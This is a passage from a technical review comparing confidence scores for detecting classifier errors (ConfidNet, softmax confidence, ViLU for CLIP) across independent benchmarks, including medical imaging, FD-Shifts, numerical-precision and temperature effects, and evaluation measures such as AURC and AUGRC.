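Lafon and colleagues use a single baseline to represent ConfidNet, the pretrained uncertainties of Kirchhof and colleagues, and the loss predictor of Yoo and Kweon. The baseline has the same four layers as ViLU but takes only the photograph's embedding as input, and they train it with squared error. The table gives AUROC, with a separate network trained for each dataset.

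| Dataset | MSP | Image-only network | ViLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.9 | 96.6 | 98.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 82.7 | 80.3 | 91.5 |
| Caltech101 (objects) | 88.1 | 89.8 | 96.7 |
| Flowers102 | 86.6 | 90.5 | 98.7 |
| Oxford Pets | 87.2 | 84.1 | 94.4 |
| Food101 | 86.4 | 82.7 | 94.8 |
| ImageNet | 80.8 | 78.7 | 89.5 |
| CC3M (captions) | 83.9 | 69.3 | 91.4 |
| CC12M (captions) | 88.8 | 74.4 | 95.2 |
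| LAION-400M (captions) | 91.7 | 80.2 | 97.3 |

In the last three rows, CLIP has to match each picture to its own caption among 1,024 candidates, which change with every batch. The image-only network does far worse than MSP there, as expected, because its score does not depend on the candidates.

With fixed classes, the image-only network beats MSP on three of these seven datasets and loses on four, including ImageNet. Its false-positive rate at 95%, averaged over all thirteen label datasets in the study, is 57.4%, which is better than MSP's 70.6% but worse than ViLU's 29.9%.

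The image-only network's lead of 6.7 points on CIFAR-10 is much larger than ConfidNet's lead of about one point with VGG-16, probably because of the errors CLIP makes. VGG-16 had fitted its training photographs and made few errors on them. CLIP never trained on CIFAR-10's labels, so it should make the same kinds of error on the training photographs as on the test ones.

Adding a second vision network can also improve on CLIP's top probability. *To Trust Or Not To Trust Your Vision-Language Model's Prediction* (2025) presents TrustVLM, which does this without changing CLIP's answers. With features from the network MoCo v2, it raised AUROC from 77.0 to 90.4 on Oxford Pets and from 78.2 to 88.3 on Flowers102, but only from 72.6 to 73.2 on types of aircraft. Its starting figures for pets and flowers are eight to ten points below those of Lafon and colleagues, who used a different version of CLIP,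 so the gains in the two papers aren't directly comparable.

### Right-or-wrong labels against loss prediction

Lafon and colleagues also trained ViLU with the older kind of target. Together with their main results, this test shows how much the inputs and the training each contribute. All figures are AUROC.

| Inputs | Training | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | Squared error on the loss | 96.6 | 78.7 |
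| Image and descriptions | Squared error on the loss | 95.1 | 84.8 |
| Image and descriptions | Right-or-wrong labels | 97.7 | 88.6 |
| Image and descriptions | Right-or-wrong labels, weighted errors | 98.3 | 89.5 |

On ImageNet, the descriptions add 6.1 points, the right-or-wrong labels add 3.8 and the weighting adds 0.9. On CIFAR-10, adding the descriptions lowers the score unless the target also changes. These figures come without a measure of spread, but on CIFAR-10 the right-or-wrong labels also score 2.6 points higher and cut the false-positive rate from 30.4% to 10.5%.

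Corbière and colleagues found the opposite when they compared TCP with right-or-wrong labels, but the two comparisons aren't quite the same. Lafon and colleagues describe ConfidNet as predicting the classifier's loss, and they regress a loss in their test. If they mean cross-entropy, their target is −log TCP, which is not equivalent to TCP in training. Like Corbière and colleagues, they also change the loss function along with the target, from squared error to cross-entropy.

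The ViLU paper gives a practical reason for avoiding loss prediction: users of a vision-language model may not know what loss it was trained with. Computing TCP doesn't require knowing the loss. It takes only a label and the softmax over the descriptions, which includes the probability of the correct one. A direct test of TCP with ViLU's inputs would be easy to run and more informative than the published comparison.

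### Why the better target might change

The most obvious difference between the two settings is how many errors there are to learn from. CLIP gets an average of 37% of its answers wrong across the thirteen label datasets, and its errors on the training photographs should resemble those it makes in use. In theory, plentiful errors favour right-or-wrong labels, which also beat TCP on vocal ornaments. Lafon and colleagues varied the amount of training data and found that ViLU needs only about 2.5% of ImageNet's to beat MSP, but they did so only with right-or-wrong labels. To test whether the number of errors explains the different results, someone would have to train with each target on fewer and fewer errors and see whether TCP overtakes right-or-wrong labels.

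Overconfidence could also matter, because the two targets are almost the same for a classifier that is nearly certain of everything but can differ widely for a less confident one. If the less confident classifier is also well calibrated, TCP is the target that distorts the ranking. CLIP fits this description better than most classifiers. In the comparison of 523 ImageNet classifiers, the best-calibrated CLIP model, with an extra classification layer trained on top, had an ECE of 1.3%, lower than 96% of the others.

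Lafon and colleagues cite this milder overconfidence to explain why MSP is hard to beat on CLIP, but they don't test how it affects the choice of target. Lowering the temperature τ would be a simple way to test this, because it would make CLIP more confident without changing any of its answers.

TCP has a further drawback when the list of classes can change. Suppose the correct description has half of the total probability and the rest is spread thinly over many others. Doubling the number of wrong descriptions by adding similar ones would lower TCP from 1/2 to 1/3. CLIP's answer would still be right, so the right-or-wrong label would stay at 1. This drawback can't explain the published result, because Lafon and colleagues compared the targets only on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, where the list is fixed.

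They tested how the finished scores perform with longer lists of captions. Increasing the number of captions from 128 to 32,768 lowered the AUROC of MSP from 92.7 to 83.7 and that of ViLU from 96.9 to 91.1. The AUROC of the image-only network fell only from 75.2 to 73.2, but it was well below the other two throughout.

### Using ViLU on other datasets

A confidence network for a vision-language model would be most useful if it worked on new lists of classes without retraining. Lafon and colleagues trained ViLU on CC12M's captions, this time with the MSP as an extra input, and applied it to twelve label datasets. The average false-positive rate was 68.6% for ViLU, 70.5% for MSP and 89.1% for the image-only network, which did worse than MSP on all twelve. Lafon and colleagues' figures show that ViLU did worse than MSP on four datasets, although they write that it beat MSP on every one. Its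 largest loss was on car models, where its rate was 84.1% and MSP's was 73.4%.

They also trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs and tested on ImageNet-V2, which has newly collected photographs of the same classes, and ImageNet-Sketch, which has drawings. The table gives false-positive rates before and after fine-tuning on five labelled pictures per class.

| Test set | MSP | Image-only, before | Image-only, after | ViLU, before | ViLU, after |
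|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 71.7 | 77.3 | 68.7 | 54.8 | 52.7 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 70.9 | 86.6 | 72.3 | 73.1 | 54.4 |

On new photographs, ViLU keeps most of its advantage without any fine-tuning. On drawings, it starts slightly behind MSP and moves ahead only after fine-tuning on the labelled examples, about 5,000 in all. The image-only network is still slightly worse than MSP on drawings after the same fine-tuning.

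## Independent benchmarks on medical images and shifted data

On six medical datasets, Bernhardt and colleagues compared nine confidence scores, including MSP, ConfidNet, DOCTOR, Trust Score, Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles. None of the others consistently beat MSP.

Three of the datasets have images 28 pixels square of organs in CT scans, colon tissue and kidney cells. The other three have larger images: breast ultrasound scans, chest X-rays with and without signs of pneumonia, and retinas with and without sight-threatening diabetic disease. The researchers trained each classifier five times from different random starts and took ConfidNet's layers and optimiser from the original code. They measured AUROC and the share of errors that pass a threshold set to keep 80% of the correct answers.

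They published the results for each dataset as box plots rather than numbers, so ConfidNet's exact gains or losses are unavailable. Across all six datasets, they found that neither ConfidNet nor any other method improved significantly on MSP by either measure.

This version of ConfidNet omitted fine-tuning, the step that produced most of the original gain with VGG-16, so the benchmark may understate the full method's performance.

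ConfidNet's training target, TCP, was also flawed on the X-ray and retinal images. Bernhardt and colleagues moved the decision threshold away from 0.5 so that the classifier would raise a false alarm on 20% of negative cases. As a result, for every image with a probability between the threshold and 0.5, the target is higher for an error than for a correct answer. For example, if the threshold is 0.3 and an X-ray gets a probability of 0.4 for pneumonia, the classifier predicts pneumonia. If the patient has pneumonia, TCP is 0.4. If the patient is healthy, the prediction is wrong but TCP is 0.6.

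The ultrasound dataset is too small to show a slight gain. Of its 780 scans, 20% are for testing, and the classifier gets about a quarter of those wrong, which leaves roughly 40 errors. With so few errors, an AUROC near 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.04, several times the gain that ConfidNet showed on CIFAR-10.

### Scans from new clinics

*Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger, 2023) tests ConfidNet on medical images that differ from the training data. Some have added noise, blur or changes in brightness. Others come from a clinic or laboratory batch, or show a kind of lesion, that was not in the training data.

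The table gives AURC in per cent, averaged over three runs, with MSP before the slash and ConfidNet after it. Lower is better.

| Dataset | Ordinary images | Corrupted | New clinic or batch | New kind of lesion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 15.3 / 15.1 | 18.6 / 18.5 | 23.1 / 22.8 | – |
| Skin lesions | 0.54 / 0.58 | 0.91 / 0.98 | 0.80 / 0.81 | 49.3 / 51.1 |
| Cell microscopy | 13.3 / 21.9 | 55.6 / 63.7 | 32.4 / 61.9 | – |
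| Lung nodules | 6.7 / 5.8 | 8.2 / 7.5 | – | 12.1 / 15.7 |

ConfidNet does better in five of the thirteen comparisons and worse in eight. Its wins are small, but some of its losses are large, including on cell images from a new batch, where its AURC is almost twice that of MSP. Bungert and colleagues write that ConfidNet doesn't outperform MSP even on ordinary test images, the setting it was designed for. This is true of the four datasets as a group, although ConfidNet has the lower AURC on X-rays and lung nodules.

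One of their examples shows how a confidence network can fail on images from a new clinic. Malignant skin lesions from one hospital were smaller, brighter and rounder than those in the training data. In these respects they resembled benign lesions, and some of them lay deep among the benign lesions in the classifier's feature space. ConfidNet takes the same features as input, so it is unlikely to distinguish these errors from correct answers.

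### The FD-Shifts benchmark

The largest independent test of ConfidNet on photographs is FD-Shifts, from *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022). It uses SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 from the original ConfidNet experiments and adds three harder datasets: CAMELYON-17 (tissue images from several hospitals), iWildCam (pictures from wildlife cameras) and BREEDS (ImageNet photographs grouped into broad categories).

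The benchmark has three types of shift. Corruption applies 15 kinds of damage, such as noise and blur, at five strengths. Subclass shift keeps the classes but changes what is in them, for example by using animal breeds that were absent from training or images from another hospital. New-class shift adds images that belong to none of the classifier's classes.

Jaeger and colleagues chose AURC as their main measure because some methods change the classifier as well as the score. A method that makes the classifier worse may raise its AUROC by adding errors that are easy to detect, but AURC penalises the extra errors.

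The table leaves out new-class shift and gives AURC in thousandths, again with MSP before the slash and ConfidNet after it. All these classifiers are convolutional networks. The benchmark also included vision transformers but did not use ConfidNet with them.

| Dataset | Ordinary images | Corrupted | Subclass shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 4.85 / 4.81 | – | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.62 / 5.32 | 93.0 / 88.8 | – |
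| CIFAR-100 | 70.2 / 72.7 | 289 / 290 | 230 / 232 |
| CAMELYON-17 | 10.1 / 5.0 | – | 143 / 132 |
| BREEDS | 8.19 / 8.30 | – | 175 / 176 |
| iWildCam | 62.3 / 143 | – | 69.5 / 144 |

ConfidNet wins five of these twelve comparisons. Its best result is on CAMELYON-17, where it halves the AURC and raises AUROC from 89.2 to 95.6. It also beats MSP on that dataset's images from new hospitals. It performs badly on iWildCam, with an AUROC of 70.8.

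The study mainly concludes that no published method beats softmax confidence across a realistic range of failures. Softmax confidence here includes both plain MSP and the MSP of probabilities averaged over 50 runs with dropout. ConfidNet has a lower AURC than the dropout version only on CAMELYON-17. Its results against plain MSP are mixed, and plain MSP is the fairer comparison for someone who can't run the network 50 times per image.

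### Two classifiers on CIFAR-100

ConfidNet's worse results on CIFAR-100 can be explained by its less accurate classifier. Jaeger and colleagues used validation images to decide, separately for each score, whether to train the classifier with dropout. On CIFAR-100, for MSP they chose a classifier without dropout, which was right on 75.1% of test images, and for ConfidNet they chose one with dropout, which was right on 73.3%. The comparison therefore reflects the accuracy of the classifier as well as the quality of the score.

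Their separate test of numerical precision gives MSP results for a CIFAR-100 classifier with 73.3% accuracy, apparently the one ConfidNet used. MSP had an AURC of 77.4 there, compared with 72.7 for ConfidNet. So ConfidNet improved the ranking of this classifier's answers, but a user who could choose either classifier would have done better with the other one and plain MSP.

On iWildCam, ConfidNet did worse than MSP even when their classifiers had the same accuracy, 76.0%. MSP had an AURC of 69.0, less than half of ConfidNet's 143.

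With the classifiers matched in this way, FD-Shifts largely reproduces the original gains on the original datasets. The table shows how many points higher ConfidNet's AUROC is than MSP's.

| Dataset | Corbière and colleagues | FD-Shifts |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.3 | 1.6 |

ConfidNet's gain on CIFAR-100 supports the method more strongly than the benchmark's headline finding suggests, because it persisted despite several changes to the original setup. Jaeger and colleagues used VGG-13 instead of VGG-16, trained it differently and got much more accurate classifiers. They also kept the last version of ConfidNet instead of the one with the best validation score, because that worked better in their tests on CIFAR-10.

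They also tested whether a threshold for ConfidNet still works on corrupted images. They chose the threshold on CIFAR-100's validation images to keep the error rate among accepted answers below 15%. It did so on ordinary test images but began to fail on corrupted ones.

### Errors and unfamiliar images

A classifier always mislabels an image from a new class, because none of the labels it can choose is correct. Success at detecting these images doesn't imply success at finding mistakes on familiar classes, or the reverse, so Jaeger and colleagues left mistakes on familiar classes out of their new-class tests. ConfidNet had a lower AURC than MSP in five of these eleven tests, a higher AURC in five and the same AURC in one. Most of the differences were very small.

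*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, first released in November 2025, makes the same separation with more scores, comparing 22 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with 20 broad classes, and TinyImageNet. ConfidNet is one of three ways of training the VGG-13 classifiers and their confidence outputs, and each combination has five random seeds. The study identifies groups of leading scores whose average ranks don't differ significantly.

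For ordinary errors on VGG-13, the leading groups consist mainly of MSP, GEN (a generalised form of entropy) and the learned confidence outputs. Learned confidence therefore ranks level with MSP, though the published summary doesn't separate ConfidNet's output from those of the other two training methods. On a fine-tuned vision transformer, GEN and MSP again lead.

The ranking changes on unfamiliar images. With VGG-13, the energy score and the largest logit do best when the new images resemble the training classes. As the images become less similar, scores based on where an image lies in the classifier's feature space do better. ConfidNet trains only on familiar classes, so there is no particular reason to expect it to do best on this task.

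### Probabilities that round to 1

Jaeger and colleagues also found that many studies may have used a weaker MSP than they intended because of rounding. In the usual 32-bit format, a two-class softmax rounds to exactly 1 once the logits differ by more than about 17, so an error with a logit gap of 18 gets the same MSP as a correct answer with a gap of 30. These ties start at a gap of about 8 in 16-bit format and about 37 in 64-bit format.

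The table shows how the AUROC of MSP changes with precision.

| Classifier and dataset | Answers rounded to 1 at 32 bits | 16 bits | 32 bits | 64 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, SVHN | 17.3% | 89.59 | 92.81 | 92.87 |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 1.5% | 91.98 | 93.73 | 93.73 |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 2.3% | 86.38 | 87.29 | 87.29 |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 81.8% | 69.30 | 85.85 | 94.90 |
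| Vision transformer, BREEDS | 52.6% | 72.65 | 88.88 | 94.35 |

The default precision worsens MSP's results by five to nine points for the vision transformers, which is enough to make almost any competing method look good by comparison, but it has almost no effect for the convolutional networks.

The original ConfidNet experiments used no transformers. If they ran at the default 32 bits, rounding could account for about a quarter of the 0.2-point AUROC gain on SVHN and almost none of the gain on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. Rounding should matter even less for AUPR-Error, because it affects only the answers with the highest scores and AUPR-Error depends mostly on those with the lowest. The FD-Shifts results also suggest that rounding explains little of the gain on CIFAR, because that benchmark computed MSP at 64 bits and ConfidNet still had a higher AUROC than MSP on both datasets.

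### What temperature does to the order

Temperature scaling prevents many of these ties, because dividing the logits by a number above 1 narrows the gaps between them. With three or more classes, it can also change the order of answers that weren't tied, as these two sets of logits show:

| Logits | MSP at T = 1 | MSP at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 2, −10) | 0.731 | 0.622 |
| (3, 1, 1) | 0.787 | 0.576 |

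In the first row, one class has a logit close to the top class's, while in the second row two classes have logits further below the top. At T = 1 the one close class gets more probability than the two distant classes together, so the first row has the lower MSP. Raising the temperature shifts probability toward classes with low logits, so the two distant classes gain more, and above a temperature of about 1.44 the second row has the lower MSP. The order can't switch with two classes, because there is only one gap between logits and a larger gap gives a higher MSP at every temperature.

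A well-chosen temperature might therefore make MSP a stronger baseline for error detection. The original experiments used temperature scaling only to compare calibration, so they didn't test this.

The available evidence suggests that the effect is small. At very high temperatures, MSP ranks answers by how far the top logit exceeds the average of all the logits. A similar score, the top logit alone, detected errors less well than MSP in FD-Shifts, with an AUROC of 92.6 against 93.7 on CIFAR-10. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) compares plain and temperature-scaled MSP on 16 combinations of convolutional network and dataset. Both versions of MSP were among the best scores on three of the four datasets, and entropy was only marginally ahead on the fourth. To settle the question for ConfidNet, someone would have to choose a temperature on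 held-out images and rerun the original comparison.

### Would another measure change the result?

One weakness of AURC is that an error with a very high score counts heavily, because few other answers are accepted at low coverage. Traub, Bungert and colleagues proposed a replacement called AUGRC in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024). AUGRC is the share of all answers that are both wrong and accepted, averaged over all coverages.

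AUGRC depends only on accuracy, a, and AUROC. Pick two answers at random and set the threshold at the score of one of them. AUGRC is the chance that the other is wrong and still passes. If the answer that sets the threshold is correct, this is a matter of AUROC. If it is wrong too, the other passes half the time. Adding up the two cases gives

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · a(1 − a) + (1 − a)²/2

For CIFAR-100 in FD-Shifts, this measure works out to about 0.055 for MSP on the more accurate classifier, 0.057 for ConfidNet, and 0.061 for MSP on the classifier that ConfidNet used. AURC gives the same order on this dataset.

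Jaeger and colleagues found that Corbière's code for computing AURC treated the error rate as zero below the lowest coverage that a threshold could reach. If 20% of answers share the top score and 1% of those are wrong, this lowers AURC by up to 0.002. The flaw favours whichever method has more ties at the top score. It doesn't affect AUPR-Error or AUROC, which provide the main evidence for ConfidNet.

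### Tables of data and recent tests of MSP

Most of these tests use images, but *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (Pugnana, Perini and colleagues, 2024) also includes tabular data. It compares 18 methods, including ConfidNet, on 44 datasets. Earlier comparisons covered at most ten datasets and seven methods. No method was clearly best, and most didn't differ significantly from one another. This makes a large, general advantage for ConfidNet unlikely, though it doesn't prove that the methods are equally good.

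A learned score can still help on tabular data. *Detecting Misclassification Errors in Neural Networks with a Gaussian Process Model* (2020) presents RED, which keeps the classifier's MSP and learns a correction to it. The correction comes from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that makes predictions from similar training examples. Where the correction is close to zero, RED's score stays close to MSP, whereas ConfidNet has to learn its whole score from scratch. With a Bayesian neural network as the classifier, RED raised the average precision for finding errors from 0.227 to 0.427 on a dataset of nursery-school applications and from 0.532 to 0.578 on one of red wines.

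However, adding a feature to a score that includes MSP can make it rank errors less well. Gogulapati combined MSP, entropy and a feature distance in a logistic regression, fitted on 1,000 held-out images that included 76 errors. The AUROC was 0.881, compared with 0.924 for the same model without the distance. The weaker ranking also meant that fewer answers could be accepted. Gogulapati set thresholds on 1,000 further images so that, with high statistical confidence, at most 5% of accepted answers would be wrong. Under this rule, 84.8% of the test images could be accepted using entropy alone, and 80.6% using the three-part score. These results come from one classifier and one random seed.

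Other work from 2026 also found MSP hard to beat without retraining the classifier. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, a score for how stable the classifier's answer is under small changes to the image had an AUROC 0.057 lower than MSP's on average. Shin and Kim found that MSP beat the energy score by 8 to 11 points on corrupted ImageNet photographs. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested classifiers that combine video with motion information. On all four datasets, MSP was within half a point of the best score that required no extra training.

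Liu and colleagues then improved error detection by changing how they trained the classifier, still using MSP as the score. They didn't compare their method with ConfidNet. It is an alternative to a confidence network only for users who are allowed to replace the classifier.

### Why the results differ from the original ones

The choice of measure accounts for part of the disagreement. ConfidNet's original lead on CIFAR-10 was 5.4 points in AUPR-Error but only 0.9 in AUROC. The medical benchmark and FD-Shifts relied on AUROC and AURC, so an exact repeat of the original result would have shown only a modest lead.

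The baselines were also stronger in FD-Shifts, which used more accurate classifiers, computed MSP at full precision and paired each score with the better of two classifiers. Under AURC, differences in classifier accuracy can outweigh differences in how well the scores rank predictions, as they did on CIFAR-100.

The large losses on iWildCam and cell microscopy need another explanation. A well-trained ConfidNet should at least match MSP on ordinary test images, since it could learn to reproduce MSP. A lack of errors to learn from is unlikely to be the reason on iWildCam, where the classifier gets 24% of the test images wrong and there are 130,000 training images. Short training doesn't explain the iWildCam result either, since ConfidNet had five passes through the data before fine-tuning and did very well on CAMELYON-17 after three.

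The most likely remaining cause is that the settings don't suit the data, though nobody has tested this. Jaeger and colleagues checked their version of ConfidNet against the original results only on SVHN and the two CIFAR datasets, where it worked. The layers, learning rates and loss all come from experiments on small images and road scenes, and anyone using them on new data would have to tune them again.

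A user can guard against such a failure by comparing ConfidNet with MSP on labelled images that neither network has trained on, and keeping MSP if MSP does better. This check is reliable only while new data resemble those images. On lung nodules, ConfidNet would have passed the check because its AURC was 5.8%, lower than MSP's 6.7%, but it did worse than MSP on nodules of an unfamiliar kind. Singh and colleagues saw a much larger reversal when they applied their confidence network to a second music collection.
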